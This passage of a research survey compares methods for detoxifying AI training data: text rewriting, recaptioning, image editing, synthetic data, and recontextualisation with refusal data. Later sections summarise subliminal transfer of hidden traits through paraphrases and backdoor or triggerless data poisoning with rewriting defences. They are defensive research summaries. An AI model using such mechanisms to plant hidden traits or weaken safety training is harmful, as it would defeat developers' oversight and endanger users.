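Suppose the rewriter is given "Idiot cyclist, they're all the same" and scores "idiot" at 6 and "careless" at 5. The toxic model scores "idiot" at 8, and the distance between the models is 0.5, so $\alpha$ is about 0.29. The score for "idiot" drops to 6 − 0.29 × 8, or about 3.7. If "careless" is not among the selected tokens, it keeps its score of 5 and becomes more likely than "idiot". Ordinary contrastive decoding, the older technique this step is based on, also subtracts a second model's scores but rules out many more words. Shao and colleagues found that this often made rewrites incoherent.

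HSPD produces 18 rewrites of each text, three at each of six temperatures (settings for how random the output is). It ranks them by

$$\text{Score} = \lambda\,(1-\text{toxicity}) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{similarity}$$

Toxicity comes from the Detoxify classifier, and similarity is the cosine similarity between vectors for the original and the rewrite. In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 0.5, which weights the two equally. Here are two invented candidates for the cyclist caption:

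| Candidate | Toxicity | Similarity | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyclists are all equally foolish." | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.880 | 0.892 |
| "This cyclist is riding carelessly." | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.805 | 0.916 |

With equal weights, the first candidate ranks higher, although it still insults cyclists as a group. The second ranks higher only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.73. The insult is part of the original's meaning, so keeping it raises a rewrite's similarity score. Shao and colleagues found the same trade-off between similarity and toxicity when they tested a reduced version of HSPD. Adding the ranking step raised the average similarity from 0.847 to 0.869, but also raised the toxicity probability of the model trained on the rewrites from 0.26 to 0.28.

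### What models learned from HSPD's rewrites

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned several text-only models on 640 rewritten texts. Each model then generated 25 continuations for each prompt taken from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about social groups. GPT2-XL's toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, fell from 0.54 to 0.18. On prompts about disability, a subject absent from the rewritten texts, it fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

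In their abstract, Shao and colleagues describe the first of these results as a drop from 0.42 to 0.18. But 0.42 is the score of a rival method, UniDetox. The untreated model scores 0.54, so the real reduction is from 0.54 to 0.18, which is larger than the abstract suggests.

The method compares less favorably with simpler ways of rewriting. All figures below are probabilities of the kinds of toxicity that the rewritten texts cover.

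| Model | Untreated | Prompt only | Prompt and ordinary contrastive decoding | HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | – | 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The prompt alone achieved little for GPT2-XL, but it accounted for most of the improvement in the three larger models. It is unclear why GPT2-XL was so different. On LLaMA2-7B, ordinary contrastive decoding did as well as HSPD. Shao and colleagues also found that suppressing toxic tokens made almost no difference once the rewriter had 7 billion parameters. A developer with a strong current model could probably do without the toxic model.

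The treatment also had drawbacks. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a given language model, and higher values usually indicate less fluent writing. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column is the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the output.

| Model | Perplexity of output | MMLU accuracy (%) | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
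| GPT2-XL | 17.53 → 21.45 | 31.81 → 30.83 | 0.43 → 0.22 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.46 → 18.42 | 40.89 → 38.60 | 0.41 → 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 16.67 → 22.87 | 34.10 → 32.79 | 0.42 → 0.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.72 → 24.96 | 39.26 → 35.08 | 0.43 → 0.21 |

Shao and colleagues call the effect on downstream performance "negligible". That is fair for GPT2-XL, which lost about one point on MMLU, but its score was already close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Falcon-7B lost 4.2 points, or nearly 30% of its margin over guessing, which seems too much to call negligible. Two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B, lost about three points each.

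The loss of variety is harder to explain, because the rewritten texts contained slightly more distinct word pairs than the originals. The share of GPT2-XL's continuations with ten tokens or fewer, including empty ones, also rose from 4.6% to 9.1%. Some of the fall in toxicity may come from this shorter, more repetitive output, which leaves fewer chances for an insult to appear.

I would not attribute the whole fall to rewriting in any case.

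Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the original versions of the 640 texts or on 640 ordinary texts. They also used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to grade the trained models, so toxicity that Detoxify misses would go unnoticed at both stages. Every model had learned from unfiltered web text before the experiment, and Shao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. They suggest that developers could use the rewritten corpus for pretraining, but their results do not show whether rewriting can prevent a model from learning toxicity in the first place.

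Rewrites can also be paired with the toxic originals to train a model's preferences. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had text-only chat models spot and rewrite their own toxic output, then used direct preference optimisation to train each model to favour the rewrite over the original. On ToxiGen prompts, the share of toxic replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 20.0%, compared with 27.8% after training on an existing set of human-curated pairs. The toxic text stays in the training data, labelled as the worse option.

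### One detoxifying text for many models

UniDetox, the rival method in HSPD's abstract, doesn't rewrite anything. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, generated a small set of text once, from GPT-2 XL, and used it to fine-tune several larger text-only models. They began by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech. They then sampled new text that the original model found likely and the toxic copy found unlikely, using the score

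$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)$$

A further rule excluded words that the original model considered improbable, since the output would otherwise have been incoherent.

Lu and colleagues explain why such text should work on a model that has never seen the hate speech. Let $\tau$ be the change in the model's parameters $\theta$ that the hate speech caused. For small changes,

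$$\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x) \approx \log p_{\text{base}}(x) + \tau^{\top} \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

and therefore

$$s(x) \approx -\tau^{\top} \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on $x$ moves the parameters. A high score means that this direction points away from $\tau$, so training on high-scoring text partly reverses what training on hate speech would do. The derivation applies only to GPT-2 XL, and the evidence that the same text works on other models is experimental.

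The method lowered toxicity probability from 0.78 to 0.28 for OPT-6.7B, from 0.60 to 0.33 for Falcon-7B and from 0.58 to 0.29 for LLaMA2-7B, but MMLU accuracy also fell, by 4.2, 5.4 and 5.5 points respectively. The results depend heavily on the learning rate (the size of each training step), although Lu and colleagues present the method as needing no adjustment for each model. At one fifth of the rate, LLaMA2-7B's toxicity probability fell only to 0.55.

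Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary samples from GPT-2 XL as a control, which HSPD lacks. This cut Falcon-7B's toxicity probability from 0.60 to 0.46, about half the reduction from UniDetox, but had almost no effect on LLaMA2-7B. Some models evidently become less toxic after fine-tuning on almost any mild text, and HSPD's figures could include a similar effect. The ordinary samples also caused most of the drop in MMLU scores on Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, perhaps because a strong model gains little from imitating a weak one.

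The detoxifying text also leaned less to the left than ordinary GPT-2 samples, which was an unintended side effect. A classifier of political leaning labelled 51% of the GPT-2 samples as left-leaning and 23% as right-leaning, compared with 45% and 30% of the UniDetox text. Lu and colleagues welcome this as more balanced, but a developer who had not measured it would have shifted a model's politics without knowing.

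UniDetox saves effort by using one set of text to detoxify many models. But it doesn't start from real examples, so it preserves nothing from the toxic data. A developer with millions of flagged captions would still have to delete or rewrite them.

### Better data for training rewriters

Developers can train a small, cheap rewriter on pairs of toxic and clean sentences, but such pairs are scarce outside English. For *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) built 16,000 pairs in German, French, Spanish and Russian by having nine open language models rewrite real toxic comments. They filtered out refusals and rewrites that kept too much of the toxicity, then ranked the rest by non-toxicity multiplied by similarity to the original.

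Multiplying behaves differently from the weighted sum in HSPD. In this invented example, the original caption has a toxicity of 0.75.

| Output | Toxicity | Similarity | Equal-weight sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the original | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Imperfect rewrite | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.36 |
| Refusal to rewrite | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.10 |

Adding the scores for similarity and non-toxicity would select the untouched original, because its perfect similarity makes up for its high toxicity. Multiplying them favours the rewrite, because an output has to do reasonably well on both. Moskovskiy and colleagues chose the product to screen out copies and refusals.

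Moskovskiy and colleagues found that in German, Spanish and Russian, small rewriters trained on 400 of the synthetic pairs per language performed better than ones trained on 400 human-written pairs. They couldn't make this comparison in French because they had no human-written set for it.

Generating the toxic half of each pair works less well. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had language models add abuse to neutral English sentences and trained small rewriters on the results. On a combined measure of non-toxicity, similarity and fluency, a rewriter trained on human-written abuse scored 0.481. Rewriters trained on synthetic abuse scored between 0.428 and 0.459, and as low as 0.322 when the language models had started from negative film reviews.

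Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety. The human data contained 390 different insults, while the synthetic sets contained between 293 and 386. One model used a single obscenity more than 15,000 times, while the most common insult in the human data appeared about 6,000 times. Lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, because the rewriter trained on the synthetic set with 386 insults scored much lower (0.338) than the one trained on the set with 293 (0.451). In the film-review sets, the models often distorted the meaning when they added abuse. For now, it is safer to collect real toxic text and generate only the clean version.

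### Lost tone and surviving claims

Automatic similarity scores miss changes that a human reader would notice at once. In one of the 4chan posts that Jiang and colleagues published with their rewrites, the poster sneers that the other person seems to want foreigners to swarm the country. The rewrite says the other person is concerned about immigration, which nearly swaps the two people's views. It also opens with an expression of understanding that the original lacks. In another rewrite, a grudging remark that electric motors might match diesel "maybe in another few years" becomes a statement that the technology is improving rapidly.

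Shao and colleagues' examples include worse failures. A crude complaint about foreigners became a statement that foreigners "just don't bother me", the opposite of what the writer meant. A claim that Jews are in charge, worded with a slur, became "the Jews have taken control". This rewrite removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory, in language that a classifier may be more likely to pass. A model trained on this pair could learn to express the same prejudice politely.

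Both kinds of failure happen because the rewriter is told to remove toxicity and preserve meaning, and it can't do both when the meaning itself is toxic. A developer could tell the rewriter to add an explanation of why the claim is false, known as recontextualisation, or could drop the example.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that strong detoxification can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and style, and that they have not systematically evaluated the damage with human raters. This matters for a model that has to understand people, because if every angry post in its training data has been made courteous, it will see few examples of how angry people sound. Rewriting models can also add artifacts. Moskovskiy and colleagues noticed that Qwen 2.5 occasionally inserted Chinese text into its European-language rewrites, even though its rewrites passed their selection more often than any other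 model's.

A text-only rewriter cannot see the photograph that a caption accompanies, a problem that did not arise in these text-only studies. "Idiot cyclist, they're all the same" contains so little information about the picture that even a perfect rewrite would make a poor caption. The rewriter would also have no reason to change a caption that is harmless on its own but cruel beside a particular image.

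### Traits that pass through faithful rewrites

A rewriter may also influence the trained model in ways that nobody can detect by reading the text. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning in 2025. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on those numbers, another copy of the same model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way.

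In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether this happens with paraphrases, which are much closer to detoxification. Using only text, they told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, with strict instructions to keep the meaning. A second model discarded any paraphrase that was not almost perfectly faithful. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model that had not been told it loved the animal.

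The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and the preference for eagles by 11.1. Preferences for two other animals rose by between two and three points, and the preference for owls showed no clear change. When the sentences were insults about dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Checking each rewrite for accuracy would therefore not have caught the problem.

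How far this applies to detoxified data is uncertain. Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences, used the same model as rewriter and student, and describe the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, pretraining on rewritten text should carry less risk. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains the results for GPT-4.1 nano.

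Mixing in clean data may not help. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes cases in which a model learned little from a fixed set of poisoned examples alone, but learned more from them as the amount of clean data grew. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced which data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Both precautions would take little effort for a developer who rewrites millions of captions with one model.

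### Rewriting as a defence against poisoned data

Rewriting can remove hidden influences as well as introduce them. In a backdoor attack, someone adds training examples that make a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) used a language model to rewrite poisoned fine-tuning data before training four text-only models on it. To guide each rewrite, they gave the rewriting model similar harmless examples from a trusted dataset. Across five attacks, the average success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Paraphrasing without the harmless examples reduced it to 41.0%.

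The difference was much greater for poison without a trigger, which weakens a model's safety training in general. Halloran and Bhatt mixed malicious examples into harmless data at a rate of 2% and measured how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with |
|---|---|
| None (before the attack) | 2.1% |
| Poisoned data | 72.0% |
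| Poisoned data after plain paraphrasing | 73.3% |
| Poisoned data after rewriting with harmless examples | 33.4% |

A paraphrase can break a trigger that depends on exact wording, but a faithful paraphrase preserves any harm in the text's meaning, as HSPD's rewrite of the conspiracy theory did. The harmless examples probably helped by leading the rewriter away from the original meaning, whereas a similarity score is higher when the rewrite stays close to it.

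In one test, the guided rewriting lengthened the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. When Halloran and Bhatt applied it to a clean instruction dataset, the trained models' average scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly. But a third of harmful requests still succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about one in fifty before the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoning survives even when another model paraphrases every sample, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well as its data.

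## Replacing captions and images with generated ones

A model that reads images can ignore the insulting caption and describe the cyclist photograph from scratch, which a text-only rewriter cannot do. If the photograph is also a problem, a diffusion model can change part of it, or developers can discard the whole pair and generate a new one. Each step removes more of the toxic original and makes the result depend more on the generators.

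### Describing the image afresh

Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Prose*, measured how much toxic text disappears when a model recaptions web images. Their dataset, PixelProse, has 16.4 million images from three web collections, with new captions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. They built it as follows:

1. They started with collections whose makers had already filtered out sexual content, and checked the least curated one against a database of known child abuse images. They removed 92 matches, which they thought were probably false alarms.
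2. They sent each image to Gemini with one of five prompts. The prompts asked for a detailed description that quoted any visible text.
3. For a random share of the images, they added the original web caption to the prompt as a hint.
4. They searched the new captions for phone numbers and other personal information, and scored them with Detoxify.

At a threshold of 0.2, Detoxify flagged 0.75% of the original captions and 0.13% of the new ones. Across the whole dataset, the number of flagged captions fell from about 123,000 to about 21,000. The share flagged as insults fell from 0.26% to 0.06%. These rates fell even though the new captions average 106 words, compared with 19 for the originals, and longer captions have more chances to include an offensive word. But 0.2 is a low threshold, and many of the flagged originals may have been harmless. The LLaVA audit used 0.8, so its figures aren't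 comparable.

Replacing only the captions leaves the images unchanged. This may be acceptable for an image-reading model, which learns to write clean descriptions, but an image generator still learns to draw what the original images show. If a captioner describes a violent photograph in bland terms, the generator could learn to draw violence in response to bland prompts. An accurate caption would at least tie the violence to words that a developer can block.

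Because the prompts told Gemini to quote visible text, toxic words in an image, such as a slur printed on a meme, may also reappear in the new caption. Similarly, the new captions contained more phone numbers and e-mail addresses than the old ones, and Singla and colleagues had to remove them.

Recaptioning also loses information that isn't visible. A web caption may name the Taj Mahal where a captioner describes only a white marble mausoleum. It may also give the date and place of a news photograph, which no description of the pixels can recover. Giving the captioner the old caption as a hint helps with names, but also passes along any abuse in that caption. Gemini evidently repeated little of it. A more cautious developer could first clean the old caption with a text rewriter and use the result as the hint.

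Captioners add information too, and some of it is wrong. One of the five prompts asked Gemini to mention age, gender and race, which it would often have had to guess from appearance. In a check of 100 images containing text, the captions got the text right for 76, got it wrong for 4 and left it out for 20. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini also describes things that aren't in the image. *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* warns that poorly calibrated checks can let through fluent captions that the image doesn't support.

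Singla and colleagues believe that PixelProse is suitable for training generative models "with low risk of harmful outputs", but they did not train one to test this.

### What new captions do to a model's abilities

The evidence about capability is much better. *OpenVision 2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained vision encoders on real images paired only with synthetic captions. A version of LLaVA built on the language model Llama 3 captioned DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images, using the original web captions as hints. During training, the encoder turned each image into vectors, and a text decoder learned to generate the synthetic caption from roughly a third of them.

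Liu and colleagues then put the encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and compared them with older ones. All the encoders below have 304 million parameters and take images of the same size. TextVQA and OCR-Bench test reading text in images, GQA tests visual reasoning, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there.

| Encoder | Captions used in training | TextVQA | OCR-Bench | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
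| CLIP trained on DataComp-1B | Web | 53.0 | 131 | 57.8 | 83.0 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | Web | 56.1 | 177 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| OpenVision | Web and synthetic | 57.7 | 315 | 62.9 | 86.4 |
| OpenVision 2 | Synthetic | 59.0 | 327 | 62.6 | 87.1 |

The first and last rows use the same image collection, so comparing them comes closest to testing the effect of the captions. But OpenVision 2 also drops CLIP's contrastive training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the captions alone. The comparison with the original OpenVision suggests that a developer can stop training on web captions without losing much. With a newer version of LLaVA, however, Liu and colleagues found larger losses on some tests. The OpenVision 2 encoder in the table scored 68.4 on a science question test, compared with 73.1 for the original. With larger images, it scored 62.3 on a chart-reading test, compared with 68.0 for the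 original.

OpenVision 2 never learned to predict web captions, so it is a possible alternative to CLIP encoders trained on abusive captions. But none of these benchmarks measures toxicity, so it is unknown whether the encoder makes the finished model less toxic.

The choice of captioner also matters. *MetaCaptioner* (2025) compared several sets of synthetic captions as training data for image-reading models. Captions from its own pipeline gave the best results on several benchmarks, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

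Captions can be too detailed for contrastive training. *TIPSv2* (2026) reports that long captions from Gemini worked poorly on their own because their detail made it easy for the model to match each image to its caption, so the model learned less. Randomly alternating them with simpler synthetic captions solved the problem. Detail is more useful when a model has to label individual regions of an image. In *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025), synthetic captions outperformed raw web captions at this task, probably in part because they mentioned about 20 times as many of the relevant concepts.

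Another risk is that generated captions repeat the same phrasing. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes vision models trained on data from Facebook and Instagram. Synthetic captions made the models better at retrieval but worse at classifying videos than user-written captions did. The developers suspected repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the video captions, and had a small language model rewrite the captions in fewer than thirty words. Replacing only flagged captions would probably reduce this problem, since many different people would still have written most of the training text.

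*Precision or Recall?* (2024) found that a caption's accuracy matters more than its completeness for image generators, although both help. This suggests that a captioner should leave out an offensive detail rather than invent a harmless replacement. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for training image generators, reports better results from several synthetic captions per image than from one.

Developers usually recaption images to improve model performance. In *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues recaptioned 19 million images from Re-LAION-5B so that image generators would follow prompts more closely. Any reduction in toxic text would be a by-product, so developers who want that reduction would need to measure it separately.

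### Changing part of the image

When the image itself is the problem, a developer can edit it. The most complete test of this idea is about privacy, not toxicity. Dinh and Jin (2026), in *Unsafe2Safe*, built a system that finds images containing faces, documents, number plates and other identifying details, and redraws those parts. It works in four steps:

1. An image-reading model, InternVL2.5, checks the image against a list of privacy criteria.
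2. If it flags the image, it writes two captions, a private one that describes everything and a public one that omits the sensitive details.
3. A text-only model, Qwen3-4B, turns the public caption into an edit instruction and invents plausible substitutes for whatever has to go.
4. A diffusion editor redraws the image. The public caption tells it what to keep, and the instruction tells it what to change.

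For the cyclist photograph, a toxicity version might use the public caption "A cyclist waits beside a car at a junction" and the instruction "Place both of the rider's hands on the handlebars".

On a labelled test set, the detector caught 97.5% of the images with private content, and 79.3% of the images it flagged had some. Dinh and Jin deliberately accepted more false alarms, because a missed image enters the training set unedited. An unnecessary edit does less harm, since the image stays in the dataset in some form.

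In flagged images from MS-COCO, the edits reduced the similarity between original and edited faces from 1 to about 0.20, and the similarity of any readable text to about 0.13. A rival tool that alters only faces left text similarity at 0.81. But when Dinh and Jin used another image-reading model to rate from 0 to 100 how fully the edits had resolved the privacy problems, these images averaged at most 37. Considerable private detail may have survived, or the model's ratings may have been too low.

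The system also changed who appeared in the images. In Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, a model labelled 80% of the people in the original images as white, but only 38% after one version of the editing. Dinh and Jin regard the greater variety as a benefit because it makes individuals harder to identify. In a detoxified dataset, the same change could be unwanted. For example, if editing changed the apparent race of people in violent images, the cleaned data would give a different picture of which groups take part in which activities.

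To measure the effect on training, Dinh and Jin trained image classifiers on each version of the data and tested them on unedited images. Indoor67 is a collection of indoor scenes.

| Training data | Accuracy on Caltech101 (%) | Accuracy on Indoor67 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 94.3 | 83.9 |
| Flagged images edited with FlowEdit, using both texts | 92.9 | 80.7 |
| Flagged images edited with a specially trained editor | 95.1 | 81.7 |
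| Flagged images deleted | 83.5 | 51.1 |

Editing was far better than deletion, but mainly because the detector had flagged so many images. Deletion removed 22% of the Caltech101 training images and 60% of those in Indoor67. The LLaVA auditors flagged only 1.35% of pairs, so editing those pairs instead of deleting them would save little data.

Dinh and Jin also fine-tuned two image-reading models. BLIP-2 wrote slightly worse captions after training on edited images. Its CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 1.41 to between 1.36 and 1.39. Qwen3-VL-2B improved, answering 70.9% of questions correctly, compared with 60.6% after training on the originals. Dinh and Jin suggest that editing can remove misleading correlations, but this seems unlikely to explain a ten-point gain, because the face-only tool, which leaves most of each image unchanged, also raised accuracy,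 to 66.3%. The result for the original images may have been unusually low.

### Repairing hateful and unsafe images

A developer could give the same system a toxicity policy in place of its privacy criteria, but the editing would be harder. Replacing a stranger's face can leave the rest of the scene intact, while removing the violence from a photograph of a beating leaves little of the original.

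The closest test on toxic images uses memes. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, Van and Wu (2025) had GPT-4o decide whether the hate in a meme came from its text, its image, both, or only their combination. GPT-4o then wrote new text or described a suitable new image. To replace an image, Van and Wu used CLIP to find the four closest matches in a collection of non-hateful images and had GPT-4o choose one, so the new image was retrieved rather than generated.

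They applied this method to 490 memes that human labellers had marked as hateful. When the hate came from the combination of image and text, they made two versions, one with new text and one with a new image. This produced 631 altered memes. A panel of seven experts judged whether each was still hateful and whether its image and text made sense together.

| Source of the hate, according to GPT-4o | Altered memes | Not hateful (%) | Coherent (%) |
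|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 280 | 93.6 | 87.5 |
| Image | 38 | 86.8 | 76.3 |
| Both | 31 | 100 | 96.8 |
| Only the combination | 282 | 82.3 | 81.2 |

Overall, 68.8% of the altered memes were both coherent and free of hate. When Van and Wu replaced the image or the text at random, only 41.8% met both criteria, so finding the source of the hate made a large difference. Memes whose image and text were hateful only in combination were the hardest to fix, and separate image and text classifiers miss them too.

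Nearly a third of the altered memes would still be unfit for training. A developer would need another check to find them, and GPT-4o may not be accurate enough to do it. When Van and Wu asked it to pick out hateful memes, it was correct about 76% of the time. The experts also rated only the memes, and a model trained on them might still learn something unwanted.

Diffusion editing of unsafe images has been used for other purposes. *PromptGuard* (2025) edits unsafe generated images into safe ones, with an instruction as simple as "Fully dressed person, safe for work" for sexual content, and uses the pairs to train a safety prompt for an image generator. It checked every pair by hand, which was feasible because it started from only 789 harmful prompts. *SafeEditor* (2025) uses 27,253 editing examples, some with as many as four rounds of changes, to train a model that repairs images after they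 are generated. *Labels or Input?* (2025) comes closer to cleaning a dataset. It uses models to rewrite the text of hateful memes and generate new, harmless images to match, but the results serve as extra training examples for a hate detector.

### Generating both the image and the caption

Fully synthetic training discards the real pair altogether. *PolyGen* tests this on CLIP-style contrastive models. Its main idea is to use several image generators, because a model trained on the output of just one can learn that generator's quirks, such as its characteristic textures, instead of the content of the images. The data comes from a chain of models:

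1. A program picks a concept, such as a type of biscuit, from a curated list, often with an attribute such as colour or camera angle.
2. The language model Mistral 7B writes a caption of up to 20 words about that concept.
3. A sampling step removes duplicates and thins out common concepts, which cut an initial 100 million captions to 13.1 million.
4. Up to four image generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL-Turbo and SANA) each draw the caption.
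5. In some experiments, Llama 3.1 also changes one detail of the caption, and the generators draw the altered version. The trained model then has to tell the two apart.

The headline result is a 19.0% improvement over SynthCLIP, an earlier method that uses one generator and one image per caption. This figure is an average of relative changes. With $M_i$ for the new model's score on task $i$, $B_i$ for the baseline's score and $T$ tasks,

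$$\Delta = \frac{100}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{M_i - B_i}{B_i}$$

Every model in the table trained on 500,000 images, so models with four images per caption had a quarter as many captions as those with one. Linear probing trains a simple classifier on the encoder's output, few-shot classification uses only five examples per class, and zero-shot classification uses none.

| Task | One generator, one image per caption | One generator, four images per caption | Four generators, four images per caption |
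|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 49.1 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Few-shot classification | 61.6 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| Finding an image from text | 11.6 | 14.8 | 16.1 |
| Finding text from an image | 15.9 | 19.4 | 21.4 |
| Zero-shot classification | 8.15 | 9.56 | 9.86 |
| Average relative change | – | +14.1% | +19.0% |

Most of the improvement came from generating four images per caption, which a single generator can do. The extra generators added about five points, nearly all in retrieval and zero-shot classification, while linear probing got slightly worse. *PolyGen* also reports a 9.1% gain on tests of whether a model captures how the parts of a caption fit together, but for a different model, trained with three generators and the altered captions. That model's average gain on the main tasks was 11.8%.

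All these models are weak in absolute terms. The zero-shot figure is the share of images for which the right label is among the model's first five guesses, and even the best model in the table scored below 10%. This is a small experiment in how to arrange synthetic data, and a developer couldn't use the resulting encoder in a serious system.

*PolyGen* also doesn't show how synthetic data compares with real data. It describes its results as narrowing the gap, but its tables include no model trained on real images. It also acknowledges that models trained only on synthetic data have consistently done worse than those trained on real data. One compromise is to use real captions with generated images. *PolyGen* cites StableRep, an earlier project that generated several images from each real caption and outperformed models trained on real images. For a toxic pair, a developer could rewrite the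 caption and generate new images from it, which would preserve some of the variety of the web.

Image generators also don't always draw what the caption describes. In one check, an image-reading model looked at images made from two versions of a caption and chose from six options what had changed, if anything. It was right for 25% of the pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 37% of those from SDXL-Turbo, compared with about 17% for guessing. Some of the errors may come from the image-reading model, but small changes in wording often seem not to appear in the image. That would be a serious problem if the change was meant to make the image safe.

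*PolyGen* gives safety as a motivation but doesn't measure it. The paper argues in its impact statement that synthetic data reduces the need for web scraping, that the concept list is cleaner than raw web text, and that the generators have been through safety training and data filtering. The last argument is weak for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because LlavaGuard rated 20% of its images unsafe in Helff and colleagues' test. *PolyGen*'s captions are about everyday concepts and should produce far fewer unsafe images, but the generator was trained on web images, so some of what it learned from them can reach the new model indirectly. Generated datasets can also contain unsafe images, so they need the same safety filters as real ones.

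## Choosing between removing, rewriting and explaining harmful material

Developers who find toxic text must choose whether to delete it, rewrite it, or keep its subject and explain why the text is harmful. Several research teams have compared these options by training similar models on differently treated data, but all of the models were text-only.

Their results apply most directly to the language model inside an image-reading model. They are harder to apply to captions, which are short and leave little room for an explanation. They are least useful for CLIP-style encoders and image generators, which don't write replies and so can't learn to refuse a request in words. None of the experiments covers harm that is visible only in an image.

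### How Safety Pretraining treats web text

Maini and colleagues scored web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe) and used the scores to decide how to treat each page. They had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier on those scores. They also gave the same scoring instructions to a larger language model, Qwen 2.5-7B. Each page received the higher of the classifier's and Qwen's scores, because they preferred false alarms to missed harm.

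| Harm score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keep the page unchanged |
| 1–3 | Rewrite the page with context that explains the harm |
| 4–5 | Write a dialogue in which an assistant refuses a related harmful request, then turn the dialogue into an educational article |

Llama 3.1 8B recontextualised texts with scores of 1 to 3, using 12 prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. Unlike HSPD, which tries to keep a text's meaning, recontextualisation deliberately adds background and a moral judgement. One original page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, often connected to racism. The published excerpt leaves out the city, the year and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs, so recontextualisation can lose facts.

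The dialogues for scores 4 and 5 make up RefuseWeb, and the articles make up a dataset called Moral Education. The articles present the same lessons in the form of ordinary web pages, so that the model is also trained on them outside conversations.

Maini and colleagues also tagged unsafe text. They inserted a special marker at random positions, equal to 5% of the passage's length, and never put it in safe text. The model learns to predict the marker when a passage is becoming harmful. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses those predictions when the finished model writes a reply:

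1. The model considers several possible continuations at once.
2. For each one, it calculates the probability that the marker would come next.
3. SafeBeam discards the half with the highest probabilities.
4. The model continues with the most likely of the rest.

If four continuations had marker probabilities of 1%, 2%, 20% and 40%, SafeBeam would drop the last two, even if they were the most fluent. It always drops half, so if every continuation were harmful, it would still output one of them.

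### What each treatment added

To compare the treatments, Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of the data. They trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and then measured the attack success rate. Benign fine-tuning of this kind can weaken safety in both image generators and language models.

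| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning (%) | Average of nine benchmarks (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8 | 42.8 | 35.2 |
| Score 0 only | 43.8 | 42.7 | 34.6 |
| Score 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6 | 43.5 | 33.0 |
| The above, plus refusals | 25.1 | – | – |
| The above, plus moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 | 33.3 |

Training only on the safest pages made the model comply more often than training on raw data. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. They also report only one figure for each dataset, so part of the five-point difference could be chance.

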